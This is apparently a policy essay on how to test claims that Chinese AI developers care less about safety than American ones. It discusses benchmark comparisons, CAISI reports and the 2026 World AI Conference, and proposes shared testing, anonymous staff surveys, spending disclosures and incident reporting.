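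*Mind the Mitigation Gap* proposes that all developers report test results before and after adding safeguards, and how well the safeguards withstand attacks. Such reports would let readers compare an open model without its filter to a closed model without its filter, and one hosted service to another. Every model should be asked the same questions in both Chinese and English.

A single benchmark score is weak evidence even when the models being compared are well matched. R1 did much worse than other models on HarmBench, a well-known test of how models respond to harmful requests. DeepSeek attributed this to questions about intellectual property, such as a request for the lyrics of a Louis Armstrong song. If DeepSeek is right, the low overall score doesn't show that R1 is more likely to help with weapons. Anyone can check the explanation by scoring each category separately.

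Collections of bad results can also mislead. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results, so CAISI's reports will contain many failures by Chinese models regardless of how American models behave. The reports support a comparison only where CAISI ran the same safety tests on American models.

### "Chinese developers care less about safety"

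The claim that one country's developers care less about safety is by far the hardest to test, because no document or benchmark directly measures motive. It is also what people often mean when they make one of the other claims. The best evidence outsiders can get is what a company voluntarily gives up for safety, such as money, computing power, staff time or an early release.

Asia Society's report on the 2026 World AI Conference draws on conversations that are more relevant than most of the usual evidence. Alvin Wang Graylin, one of the contributors, spoke to people in the industry and close to the regulators, and found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority of their own. But he doesn't name these people, and his account includes no similar conversations with employees of American companies, which a comparison would need.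 Some of those employees might have said much the same.

It is hard to tell whether a company does little safety testing because it lacks the computing power or because it doesn't want to test. Anyone making the claim would also have to specify whether "safety" includes content safety.

The usual evidence is far too weak to show that one country's developers focus less on safety. A missing safety report may reflect custom, and a weak safeguard may reflect a lack of skill or money. Speeches are easy to make, and a law can force a company to act regardless of what its managers want. Voluntary sacrifices such as Z.ai's delay are better evidence, but there are still too few to compare the two countries.

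### Evidence that people could gather now

Shared outside testing would be the best way to test the claim about safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tried a version of it. Each ran its own tests on the other's models and published the results, and OpenAI explained that both companies relaxed some of the filters around their models for these tests. An exchange between an American and a Chinese company would be politically harder, but open-weight models can be tested without one. CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab could each run an agreed set of tests on the same Chinese and American open-weight models and check whether their results match.

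Closed models are harder to include because nobody can compel all the companies to take part. Asia Society found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab can demand access to other companies' models before release, and the lab also builds its own models. Several people at the conference argued for an international standard for safety evaluations, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's work. Another proposal was for countries to recognise each other's tests.

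Staff surveys could provide information that companies don't publish. Researchers could give employees in both countries the same anonymous questionnaire, in Chinese and English, asking whether their company tested its last model for help with weapons, whether anyone outside the product team can delay a release, and whether a bad test result has ever changed a release. The Future of Life Institute sends its survey to companies, which can decline to answer. In 2026, for the first time since the survey began, xAI did not respond.

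A survey method called randomised response can protect employees who may fear that their employer will identify them. Everyone privately tosses a coin before answering a question such as "Have you seen your company release a model with safety tests unfinished?" Those who get heads answer yes whatever the truth is, and the rest answer honestly, so a yes doesn't prove that the respondent has seen this happen. If 60% answer yes, about 50 points come from the coin and the other 10 from the half who answered honestly, so the true share is about 20%. The method needs many respondents. With 100, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points, which makes the method more useful for a whole country's developers than for one start-up.

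Figures on safety spending would help test such a claim if companies counted the same things. They could report the number of people who test for severe risks and the share of computing power those tests use, and list content filtering separately. Z.ai and Anthropic have both written documents for stock-market investors, who could ask for these numbers. Auditors could check the numbers more easily than a statement about values.

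Regulators already hold some of the missing records. Chinese companies submit their test questions when they file a chatbot, and the CAC could publish how many of those questions concern weapons or cyberattacks without revealing the questions. California could do the same with the notices of serious incidents it receives under SB 53. Officials would need common definitions of an incident and its severity to make the two countries' figures comparable. According to Asia Society, participants in a session at the Shanghai conference proposed such definitions and cited the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea.
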